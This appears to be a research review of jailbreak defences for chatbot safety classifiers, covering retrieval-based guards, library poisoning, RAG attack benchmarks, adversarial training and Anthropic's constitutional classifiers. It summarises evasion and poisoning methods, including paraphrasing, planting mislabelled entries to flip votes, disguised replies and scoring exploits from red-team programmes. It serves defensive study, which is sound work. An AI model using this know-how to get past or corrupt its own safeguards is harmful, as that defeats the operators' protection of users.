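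The loop can't learn from attacks that the output check misses. Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent, with its stores full, on attacks that had drawn a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B. The input checks missed 13.7% of them, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those. Out of 1,000 such attacks, the system would block 863 at the input, catch and learn from about 22 more, and miss about 115. By the formula above, an average of about five attacks would get past both checks before the first one that the system could store.

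If the library were empty, the input checks would miss easy attacks as well as hard ones, so the output check would catch a larger share of the attacks that got past them. That may help explain the rapid early progress. It also suggests that learning slows as the library fills, because the attacks that still get past the input checks tend to be ones the output check also misses.

The system would learn more from a more sensitive output check. AutoDefense, which has several language-model agents examine every reply, caught 47.3% of the same set of successful attacks. However, it did not screen the inputs first, so its 47.3% includes easy attacks and is not directly comparable to the 15.9%.

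### The paraphrase test

Chang and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to evade the similarity search. They had the language model GPT-4o mini replace words with synonyms in the 1,440 prompts from the main test. It did this for up to 20 rounds, stopping once the similarity to stored attacks fell below the threshold.

| Share of the 1,440 prompts that | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
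| escaped the similarity search | not reported | 16.1% |
| also escaped the strategy check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| then drew a harmful answer | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Surprisingly, the paraphrased attacks were less successful than the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest that replacing words damaged the features that made the prompts work. The figures support this explanation. Among prompts that escaped the input checks, about 71% of the originals drew a harmful answer, compared with 42% of the paraphrased ones.

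The result is weak evidence of how GuardrailAgent would fare against a capable attacker. An attacker who noticed that paraphrasing weakened an attack would send the original instead, and could succeed at least 4.9% of the time. The paraphraser received feedback only from the similarity search, not on whether a version also escaped the strategy check or still worked on the chatbot. It also changed only words, and a different scene or sentence structure might have moved the embedding further while keeping the attack effective.

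The test does support using two different checks. The strategy check caught 184 of the 232 prompts (79%) that the search missed. Synonyms can make a prompt less similar to stored text without hiding the method behind it.

In another test, the researchers added standard manipulative instructions to the end of each prompt to confuse the language model doing the checking. The most damaging version cut detection from 93.1% to 85.9%, which doubled the share of missed attacks. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the model had obeyed the instructions. They say detection fell because the extra text made the prompts less similar to the stored attacks and strategies.

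### Instances or strategies?

A stored attack generalises differently from a stored strategy. Its embedding reflects both the attack's topic and the framing around it. If the framing is a long template, it dominates the embedding, and one stored example can match the same template on any topic. If the framing is short or varies each time, the topic matters more, so the stored example may miss the same trick on another topic and instead match a harmless question about the original one.

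A strategy describes only the method, such as using stories within stories to obtain dangerous instructions. It can apply to any topic, but a language model has to judge whether a prompt fits it, which takes longer than comparing embeddings. It may also fit harmless prompts, since people write stories within stories for other reasons.

When Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent's two input checks separately, strategy summaries alone caught most kinds of attack. Stored prompts were more useful against the two attack methods that repeatedly rewrite a prompt, because the results varied too much for a short summary to describe. The feedback loop also learned these attacks least well, so even stored prompts were an imperfect defense against them.

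Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, built a system that starts with no strategy rules and writes its own. A language model scores each reply for harm from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a successful attack. After a successful attack, the system writes a rule that names the attack method, describes its structure and tells the chatbot to refuse, without mentioning the harmful topic. For later prompts, a language model labels the method and retrieves up to two matching rules.

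They sent prompts in batches of 20, using one attack method at a time. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch for all four methods. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate averaged 32% without a defence and 1.6% with the rules, a figure that includes the early attacks the system learned from.

This was a favourable test for stored rules. Each series of prompts used a single attack method, so a rule learned from an early attack suited all the later ones, and none of the four methods was the kind of repeated rewriting that GuardrailAgent handled poorly. The abstract also describes the system as robust to an attack that combines methods to avoid triggering its rules, but the paper gives no figures for that test. Some reported success rates are as low as 0.1%, which is less than one success in the 520 prompts of the test collection. The paper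 doesn't explain how this is possible for a system that needs at least one successful attack to learn from.

Memory may not have been necessary for such low rates. AegisLLM, a system of several cooperating language models that stores nothing between requests, let through an average of 2.0% of attempts across the same four attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. However, Hu and Hooi found that their own system became much weaker when they stopped it from adding rules.

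The rules also caused more false alarms. With an empty memory, the system refused 3.6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. After it had learned from all four attack methods, it refused 9.6%, despite the abstract's claim that refusals do not increase as the memory grows. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to errors by the model that labels each prompt, which mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. These errors have no effect when the library is empty, but they can trigger refusals once it contains rules.

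### Storing harmless counterparts

To avoid such false alarms, *Membrane* learns each entry from a harmful prompt paired with a harmless counterpart, and its entries also describe which requests to allow. Without this paired learning, *Membrane* refused 15.3% of harmless requests instead of 3.5%, and more attacks succeeded.

They also compared Membrane with RAD, an earlier guard whose memory lacks harmless counterparts. With RAD, the chatbot answered an average of 36% of harmful prompts across six attacks and refused about 3% of harmless ones. With Membrane, it answered 11% and refused about 4%. The two systems also differ in other ways, including how they filter search results, so the harmless counterparts may not account for the whole difference.

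Entries learned from one attack also helped against others. Membrane's F1 score averaged 92.8 out of 100 when the library and the test came from the same attack, and 80.8 when they came from different attacks. The researchers describe this as keeping 87% of the performance, but Membrane apparently scored about 61 with an empty library. Entries from a different attack therefore provided about 60% of the improvement that entries from the same attack did.

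To test how the system handles a new attack, they left one attack out of the library and then sent it as a stream of 320 harmful and 320 harmless prompts. The system judged each prompt before learning from it. The table compares a fixed library with one that kept learning, both measured at the end of the stream.

| New attack | Harmful prompts answered, fixed → learning | Harmless prompts refused, fixed → learning |
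|---|---|---|
| Character-level disguise | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% |
| Request nested inside another task | 13.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 3.6% |
| Search over many rewrites | 15.9% → 8.0% | 2.8% → 4.5% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| Attacker that develops its own strategies | 32.8% → 20.7% | 2.5% → 3.8% |
| One prompt refined repeatedly | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% |

Learning from missed attacks almost eliminated successful attacks that used the character-level disguise, but made almost no difference against repeatedly refined prompts. GuardrailAgent had similar difficulty with these prompts, which suggests that neither stored prompts nor stored strategies capture them well.

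In a corresponding test with AI agents that use software tools, learning from missed attacks cut the success rate of persuasive rewriting from 73.9% to 34.5%, but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 5.1% to 17.0%.

The conditions were easier than those an operator would face. Every harmful prompt came with a ready-made harmless counterpart, which a real system would have to write itself. Attacks of a single kind made up half of the stream, so the system saw many examples in a short time. The feedback, however, came from a separate model without access to the correct labels. Replacing its judgements with the correct ones changed the final F1 scores by at most 1.6 points in the chatbot tests, so mistakes in the feedback had little effect there.

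### Noticing an attack in the first place

Whether the system stores prompts or strategies, it has to recognise that it missed an attack before it can learn from it. This is especially hard when neither the input nor the reply looks unusual. AdaptiveGuard, a guard that retrains itself when it sees inputs unlike its training data, never reacted to two of the six new threats in the Sangfor study, both of which were misinformation in ordinary language. Its final F1 score on one of them was 19 out of 100.

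Sangfor's own system, described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, uses a nearest-neighbour search to look for new topics. It compares the embedding of each conversation x with its ten closest training examples, x₁ to x₁₀, and calculates the average distance:

novelty(x) = (1/10) · Σ (1 − sim(x, xᵢ))

The score is one minus the average of the ten similarities, so an average of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile for its own training examples and groups them by similarity. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, it goes to human reviewers. A library could support the same calculation, and a poor search result would warn that the input is unfamiliar to the classifier. However, a rare attack might never form a group of 30, and the system relies on staff, customers and published research to find new disguises.

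After a reviewer confirms a threat, the system generates about 4,000 training examples and retrains the guard. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours with Sangfor's earlier manual method. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that generate examples handled poorly.

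Sangfor's researchers chose retraining partly because they believe stored attacks generalise weakly to variants. They did not test this belief, since their experiments included no guard with a library. Adding an entry to a library is faster than a 16-hour retraining cycle, but one entry may not cover the variants that 4,000 generated examples do. An operator could use both, storing the first confirmed example at once and retraining later.

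Sangfor chose to have a person confirm each new threat. This slows the system down but makes it harder for false reports to enter the data the guard learns from.

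## Can outsiders corrupt or infer what is in the library?

Anyone who can change the entries a classifier looks up can change its verdicts without touching the model. The label-swapping test by Chen and colleagues showed how much the verdicts can change, although outsiders could rarely relabel a whole library. They may not need to, because a search returns only a few entries for each input, and a few bad ones among them can be enough to change the verdict.

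### Three ways in

Many services let users report harmful content and appeal wrongful blocks. If these feed the library, a group of people could keep reporting a harmless phrase until the operator stores it as disallowed. The classifier may then block anyone who uses similar words. A successful false appeal would add harmful text labeled "allowed".

Outsiders could also corrupt a library that collects examples automatically from public sources. GuardrailAgent, from Chang and colleagues, appears to have stored ordinary requests as attacks by accident, and someone could publish a misleading dataset on purpose. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a guard model that developers retrain on collected attacks. Corrupting 1% of the training data produced error rates of up to 100% on chosen kinds of harmless text and 96% on harmful text. Screening submissions beforehand caught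 about 90% of the corrupted ones.

If a system stores everything it collects as disallowed, planted entries can cause only false alarms in a similarity search or a vote, because an extra disallowed entry never adds a vote for allowing a text.

The third way to corrupt the library is through a language model that labels candidate entries. Operators use these models because human labelling is slow and expensive. A disguise that fools the classifier may also fool the labelling model, and the system would then store the disguised text as allowed and use it to judge later copies.

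The model that wrote the explanations in Class-RAG's library had to justify whatever label it received, so a wrong label would probably come with a plausible explanation. An operator therefore can't use the explanation to check the label. The label-swapping test left the explanations out, so it doesn't show how much more a bad entry would influence the classifier with one.

### How many bad entries can a vote absorb?

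Suppose nine neighbours vote on a harmful text, seven for "disallowed" and two for "allowed". An attacker adds an entry labelled "allowed" that is closer to the text than the existing neighbours are, which pushes out the most distant one. In the worst case, each added entry pushes out a neighbour labelled "disallowed". The count then goes from 7–2 to 6–3 with one bad entry, 5–4 with two and 4–5 with three, which changes the verdict to "allowed".

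In general, if the correct label has a votes and the other has b, the verdict survives e bad entries as long as

a − e > b + e, or e < (a − b) / 2

The attacker may need more than three entries. If the two neighbours that already had the wrong label were the most distant, the first two bad entries would replace only those, and the count would stay at 7–2. The attacker would then need five entries in total to change the verdict.

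The number of planted entries needed to overturn a vote does not depend on the size of the library. Three well-placed entries can overturn a 7–2 vote whether the library holds 100 examples or 40,000. But they affect only inputs close to them, so an attacker who wants to change verdicts on many topics has to plant entries near each one.

A vote that gives closer neighbours more weight, like kNNGuard's, can be much easier to overturn. Suppose all 13 neighbours are rejected examples at a distance of 0.5, so each has a weight of 2. A single allowed entry at a distance of 0.04 has a weight of 25. It replaces one neighbour, and the other 12 have a combined weight of 24. The score falls from 1 to 0.49, which is enough to overturn the unanimous vote if the threshold is 0.5. Someone who writes both the planted entry and the later input can make the two almost identical. Capping the weight of each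 vote would reduce this risk.

### What a certificate covers

In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved the same limit for unweighted nearest-neighbour votes in general. Their result is a certificate, a proof that no attacker who adds, removes or alters up to a given number of entries can change a particular verdict. In tests on images of handwritten digits and small photographs, it gave stronger guarantees than two earlier methods, which train many models on different parts of the data and have them vote. One bad example can corrupt several voters in those methods but only one in a nearest-neighbour vote.

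Jia and colleagues used votes far larger than those in content moderation. With their usual 5,000 neighbours, a unanimous vote can withstand 2,499 bad entries, while the 16 neighbours in Xiaohongshu's system can withstand at most seven. An operator could consult more neighbours, but Jia and colleagues found that larger votes were less accurate without an attack. A larger vote also needs many relevant examples for every kind of input, and kNNGuard's entire library has only 100.

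They strengthened the guarantee for a related method, in which every example within a fixed distance votes, by considering several inputs together. For example, an attacker with three bad entries might be able to change either of two verdicts but not both. This helps a safety classifier less, because the proof groups inputs with different predicted labels, and with only two labels a group can contain at most two inputs. An attacker may also need only one harmful text to get through.

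Even a valid certificate guarantees only that the verdict matches the one a clean library would give. That verdict may be wrong, or right by a narrow margin. An attacker who also rewords the harmful text can look for a version that the classifier flags by a 5–4 vote instead of 7–2, and then a single bad entry is enough to flip the verdict.

The proof requires each entry to control at most one vote, so it does not cover a language model that reads the examples. Such a model reads all the examples together and produces a single verdict, so one entry can change how it interprets the others. The model may even treat part of an entry's text as an instruction. Class-RAG has some protection because it always retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples. Entries falsely labelled safe can displace only the two safe examples, so the model still receives two unsafe ones, though nothing guarantees how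 it will respond.

An operator could restore the vote by running the reader model once with each example and counting the verdicts. Each bad entry would then control one verdict, and the formula would apply again. With nine examples, this would require nine calls to the model instead of one, and the model could no longer compare examples with each other.

### Evidence from question answering

Much of the evidence on corrupted libraries comes from systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks added texts to the library to make the system give a chosen wrong answer or refuse to answer. In the main set-up, the system retrieved five texts for each question and passed them to GPT-4o-mini.

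All three retrievers tested were vulnerable. On a set of questions from Google searches, the seven attacks designed to make the system give a chosen wrong answer succeeded between 52% and 100% of the time, depending on the attack and the retriever. Without an attack or a defence, the system answered 82% of the same questions correctly. The next table gives averages over those seven attacks with the main retriever.

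| Defence | Chosen wrong answer given | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% |
| Rewording the question before the search | 79% | 12% |
| Removing texts with improbable wording | 78% | 14% |
| Making the model explain its answer and judge the texts | 50% | 45% |
| Answering from each text separately, then combining | 27% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 71% |

Answering from each text separately, which resembles the repeated-reader vote described above, reduced the attacks' success by about two-thirds but left the system far less accurate than it had been without an attack.

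TrustRAG, which removes suspicious clusters of texts and lets the model draw on its own knowledge, did best. Its accuracy was often more than 20 points lower than that of the same system with no defence and no attack, and on another dataset, SQuAD, it was about 50% instead of 93%. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG often discarded every retrieved text, even when all were genuine. A safety classifier with this defence would often have to judge inputs without examples.

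The measure of similarity also mattered. The dot product multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds the results, which gives

dot product = length of first × length of second × cosine similarity

When texts are ranked by dot product, a planted text can rank highly because its embedding is long, even if the embedding points in a less relevant direction. Cosine similarity removes this advantage. On the original collection, the choice of measure made little difference to most attacks, but it raised the success rate of one from 0% to 97%. When the collection contained more correct texts, switching from cosine similarity to the dot product raised the average success rate of the seven attacks from about 18% to 32%. An operator can avoid the problem by scaling every embedding to length 1, which makes the two measures identical.

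Adding five correct texts per question cut the average success rate of the seven attacks from 78% to 18%, and adding thirty cut it to 7%. However, Zhang and colleagues began each added text with the exact question the attacker had targeted, which made it very likely to be retrieved. An operator who doesn't know the target can't do this, so ordinary additions to a library would probably help less.

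Retrieving texts only when the language model's first answer was uncertain also reduced the risk. Against one system that did this, the seven attacks succeeded between 4% and 12% of the time. A classifier could similarly search its library only for borderline inputs, but a bad entry is most likely to change the verdict on those inputs.

The benchmark assumes that the user asking the question is honest. So does *RAGuard* (2026), a newer defence that trains the retriever against false passages and filters what it returns. A safety classifier can't rely on this assumption, because the person who plants an entry may also write the text it classifies and can word that text to match the entry.

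### A retriever that recognises unsafe text

Filtering can also take place during the search. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *ShieldRAG*, trained a retriever to judge both whether a document is relevant and whether it is safe. Its score for a document d and a question q is

S(q, d) = u(q, d) + λ · s(d)

Here u measures relevance, s is the estimated probability that the document is safe, and λ sets how much safety counts. The retriever also discards documents whose estimated toxicity is too high. To train it, Yang and colleagues used a language model to produce harmful versions of harmless passages, and repeatedly updated that model to make the harmful versions harder to recognise. Another training term kept the retriever's ranking close to the original.

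In one set of tests, planted harmful passages made up 0.05% of the collection. On four question-answering datasets, an ordinary retriever returned at least one planted passage among its top five results for 67% to 99% of questions. TrustRAG reduced this to between 37% and 76%, and ShieldRAG reduced it to zero. When the planted passages were aimed at particular topics, ShieldRAG's rate was 2% to 3%. ShieldRAG still found the correct documents about as often as an ordinary retriever did without an attack.

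Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both studied question answering, not safety classification. ShieldRAG's method would need a major change to work in a safety classifier, because a classifier needs correctly labelled harmful examples, while a question-answering system can discard every harmful document. About half of Class-RAG's original library is unsafe, and a retriever that avoided unsafe text would leave out the entries that help the classifier recognise attacks.

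A safety-aware retriever could instead estimate whether each text is safe and compare that estimate with the stored label. For example, it might send an entry labelled "allowed" to a human reviewer if it rated the text unsafe. This would catch obvious false labels, but the estimate comes from another safety classifier, which might also misclassify a reworded text.

### Inferring what is stored

*Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) found that outsiders can sometimes infer which examples are in a service's library without changing it. Spreading the retrieved examples over several prompts reduced the leak.

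Knowing which attacks the operator has stored could save an adaptive attacker a lot of trial and error, because it would show which attacks are probably too risky to reuse and where the library has gaps. Someone who had planted an entry could also find out whether the operator had accepted it. A classifier that returns only "allowed" or "disallowed" should reveal less than a service that writes full answers, but one that shows users the examples behind its verdict would reveal what is in the library.

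### Controlling what enters the library

Operators can also try to keep bad entries out of the library, or limit the harm they do once inside, with controls such as agreement between labellers, provenance records, delayed activation, regression tests and rollback. Zhang and colleagues tested none of these, and there seems to be no published measurement of how well they protect a safety classifier's library from deliberate corruption. Their likely strengths and weaknesses can be inferred from how a library works.

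ADRAG's rule that all labellers must agree makes false labels harder to plant if the operator assigns the labellers. Suppose an attacker controls 5% of a large pool, and the operator picks three labellers at random for each candidate. The attacker would control all three for about one candidate in 8,000, so planting the three entries needed to overturn a 7–2 vote would take about 24,000 submissions on average. If labellers can choose their own items, the attacker's accounts can all choose the same one, and the rule no longer protects the library.

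Agreement also does nothing about correctly labelled entries that resemble harmless text, and an attacker could write such entries on purpose.

**Provenance records.** The operator records where each entry came from, who labelled it and when, and can then limit each source to one vote per input. With that limit, an attacker would need three separate sources, not just three entries, to overturn the 7–2 vote. How well the limit works depends on the checks that stop one person from posing as several sources.

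Operators can delay activating a new entry by first running it in a trial mode, in which the system records how the entry would have changed verdicts but does not apply the changes. Reviewers can then look for suspicious changes. This slows the response to new attacks, so an operator might activate urgent disallowed entries at once and hold back allowed ones, accepting some false alarms to respond faster. That would be riskier with Class-RAG, because its reader readily follows unsafe examples.

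Before each update, the operator runs regression tests on texts with known verdicts to check whether any verdict has changed. A random sample can easily miss a local change. If a bad entry affects one input in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 random inputs has about a 10% chance of including an affected one, and a set of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. Retesting past inputs close to each new entry would be more efficient, since the entry is most likely to affect those.

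If an update causes problems, the operator can restore an earlier copy of the library. But if the system has used a bad entry to generate other examples or train the reader, deleting the entry won't remove those effects, and the operator will need provenance records to trace them. Restoring the library also doesn't change past verdicts, so a platform would have to rescreen the posts it published or blocked while the update was live.

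## How does retrieval compare with other ways of making a classifier robust?

Developers can try to make a classifier harder to fool without using a retrieval library, which they would have to guard against bad entries. They can train the model on altered text, switch off the parts of it that an attack exploits, give it the prompt and the reply together, or combine a check that uses little compute with one that uses more. Most of these methods can also work with a library.

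### Changing the model

The simplest method is to also train the classifier on reworded copies of its training examples, each with the original label. Classifying a text afterwards takes no extra computation, but someone has to think of each kind of rewording in advance.

Gradient-based adversarial training uses the model's own weaknesses to choose the alterations. For each training text, the developer calculates a gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the numbers representing the words would raise the model's loss fastest. The fast gradient method takes one step of length ε in that direction:

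δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

If g is (3, 4), its length ‖g‖ is 5, so with ε = 1 the step is (0.6, 0.8). The model then trains on the shifted numbers with the original label. These numbers rarely correspond to real words, so the method prepares the model for rewording only indirectly.

Suppression can make a classifier more robust without retraining by switching off attention heads, small components of a language model that each pass information between the words of a text. Researchers can set one head's output to zero and classify a set of attacked texts again. If accuracy rises, the attack was working partly through that head, and the operator can leave it off.

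### Three defences on two datasets

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, compared these three methods with a baseline that had no defence. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of two datasets. Jigsaw contains online comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups generated by GPT-3.

The attacked test sets started from 7,400 texts from each dataset. An attack with full access to the classifier used gradients to find damaging changes to the numbers representing the words, then substituted real words close to the changed numbers. It fooled BERT on 68% of the Jigsaw texts and 69% of the ToxiGen texts, and RoBERTa on 33% and 61%. Only the texts that fooled the classifier went into the test sets, so an undefended classifier scores about zero on them.

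The table gives accuracy on ordinary text, then on attacked text.

| Model and dataset | No defence | Two heads suppressed | Gradient-based training | Training on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 0.0% | 94.7%, 66.0% | 95.0%, 42.7% | 88.7%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 0.0% | 93.9%, 73.1% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 0.2% | 81.4%, 29.1% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 82.9%, 45.3% |
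| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 0.0% | 85.5%, 29.8% | 86.9%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

On ToxiGen, training on altered text was clearly the best defence and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. On Jigsaw, suppressing two heads did as well as or better than either kind of training and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one point, whereas training on altered text lowered it by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Some of the differences between defences are tiny. Judging by the percentages, each comparison seems to have used about a tenth of the successful attacks, in which case BERT's 66.0% and 65.8% on Jigsaw differ by a single text.

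### Why did the best defence differ?

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to how the classifiers work internally. On Jigsaw, the classifiers relied heavily on a single head. Switching it off lowered RoBERTa's score by 11.6 points on a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, while switching off the most important head on ToxiGen lowered the score by about half a point. The attack also exploited the main Jigsaw head more than any other, so removing that head blocked the attack's main route. The ToxiGen classifiers relied on many heads, so there was no single weak point to remove, but this may have let them learn from altered examples without disrupting anything essential.

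The same explanation might account for why gradient-based training was unstable on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked text fell from 69.0% after one pass through the training data to 12.4% after two. The table shows the result from the best of ten passes, and an operator without a similar set of attacks to test on wouldn't know when to stop training.

However, the make-up of the Jigsaw test is a simpler explanation. Only 583 of its 7,400 comments were toxic. Even if the attack succeeded on all of them, at least 88% of its successes against BERT and at least 76% of those against RoBERTa were harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flagged after the attack changed them. A program that labelled every comment harmless would therefore beat all three defences on the attacked Jigsaw texts, and would score 92% on the ordinary ones. Any change that makes a classifier flag fewer comments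 will look like a gain in robustness on this test.

Suppression seems to have had exactly that effect. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the share of toxic comments in the ordinary test, suppression cost RoBERTa 1.67 points of accuracy with 10% toxic comments and 36.88 points with 90%. If a is the accuracy lost on toxic comments and b the accuracy lost on harmless ones, then

0.1a + 0.9b = 1.67

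0.9a + 0.1b = 36.88

The solution is a ≈ 41 and b ≈ −3, meaning that suppression lowered recall on toxic comments by about 41 points and improved accuracy on harmless ones by about 3. The overall drop is small because only 7.9% of the test comments are toxic, so the two effects nearly cancel. An operator who switched off these heads would let through a great deal of undisguised abuse.

About half the ToxiGen texts were toxic, so the result for altered text is better evidence. But the test was static, because the attack targeted the undefended classifier and the defended versions were tested on the same texts without a new attack. The altered training examples also came from the same attack as the test. The detectors described earlier, which read a chatbot's internal signals, did well on static tests but missed most attacks designed against them.

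Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2, an older guard model with 1,024 heads, and fooled it 80.5% of the time on ToxiGen. Switching off one head restored 37.3 points of accuracy on the attacked texts. None of the ten heads that the attack exploited most was among the ten most useful for ordinary classification, so suppression might harm ordinary classification less here than it did on Jigsaw, but they did not measure this. The benefit of suppression also varied with the group a text was about. Suppressing two heads in BERT restored 40.6 points on attacked ToxiGen statements about Native Americans but only 9.8 points on those about Chinese people, the weakest recovery in that dataset.

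### Training data from a written policy

Anthropic has tested trained classifiers against human attackers on a much larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built guard models to keep a chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to block and allow. For example, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

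A language model without safety training wrote prompts and replies for every category on the list. The researchers then created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising these, and had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of known ones. They also added large collections of harmless text to limit false positives. Like the toxicity study, this approach trains on altered text, but it uses far more kinds of alteration. In later tests, detection generally improved with more data, more kinds of alteration and larger models.

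One guard checked the prompt. A second scored the reply after each token the chatbot wrote and cut the reply off once the score passed a threshold.

The researchers offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They knew the system's design and received feedback on their submissions, so the test was adaptive. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. No report contained more than five answers that matched the unguarded model's detail.

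The most successful participants mostly exploited the scoring. Some reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, which goes beyond rewording as defined here because it changes the questions' meaning. Others drew out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. Strategies that keep the harmful request explicit, including some well-known universal jailbreaks, did not appear in the successful reports.

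The prototype that achieved this result refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no commercial service could accept. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version on smaller models, with a constitution limited to chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Fewer than 5% of automatically composed attacks succeeded against it, compared with 86% when the chatbot had only its own safety training. Human attackers never targeted this version, so the strongest evidence of robustness comes from the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

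The study also tested a larger general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 32 labelled examples in its prompt instead of training. It was less robust than the trained guards, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run. The cost estimate assumes that the system could store and reuse the long prompt, which implies that the examples were the same for every input. The comparison therefore favours training over fixed examples, but it doesn't show how well retrieved examples would have worked.

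### Judging the prompt and the reply together

A guard that checks only the prompt or only the reply can miss harm that is obvious when the two are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two such weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the prompt looked innocent, or have the chatbot disguise its reply so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

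Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then rereads it with the reply as the reply is written. A disguised reply is easier to recognise alongside the instructions for disguising it. The training did not change, since the existing prompt guard worked well in the new role. However, using the larger of the two guards to read both the prompt and the reply increased compute by about half.

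Such disguises also make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Layering cheap and expensive checks

Most traffic is harmless and doesn't need a careful look. In a cascade, a cheap check reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share f of traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

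c₁ + f · c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the initial check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second check on all traffic. With faster models and other engineering improvements, the total reduction in compute from the original exchange classifier reached a factor of 5.4.

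The first stage now used most of the compute, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. The probe takes numbers the chatbot already computes internally as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results, which requires almost no extra compute. In training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so average compute fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's.

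For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, this kind of mixture outperformed a pair of ordinary classifiers, because a probe and a classifier tend to make mistakes on different inputs. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

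A cascade misses every attack that its first stage doesn't flag. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches only about 90%. The first stage can have a very low threshold for flagging inputs, though, because its false alarms lead only to a second check.

The table shows how the four designs fared against paid human attackers. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cost is relative to the first design.

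| Design | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last design certainly uses less compute than the first. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the counts are so small and because the target questions, the payment rules and the chatbot behind the guards changed between tests. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The paper compares the last design's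 refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either cascade, and the final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether a long test finds a jailbreak therefore depends as much on the testers and their tools as on the classifier.

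### Classifiers in current products

When Anthropic launched the chatbot model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it managed these trade-offs by setting the classifiers to be cautious and sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is far above the weapons classifier's 0.05% refusal rate, but a session can contain many requests, and the new classifiers covered cybersecurity and almost all of biology.

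The classifiers have changed several times since. Three weeks after the launch, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts using the technique that had prompted US export controls, though that figure covers only this one known technique.

In August, Anthropic reduced false positives in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work in which staff rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology questions then caused about 85% fewer transfers to the less capable model. The new classifier still blocked professional research that could be used for both medicine and weapons, so many legitimate biologists benefited little.

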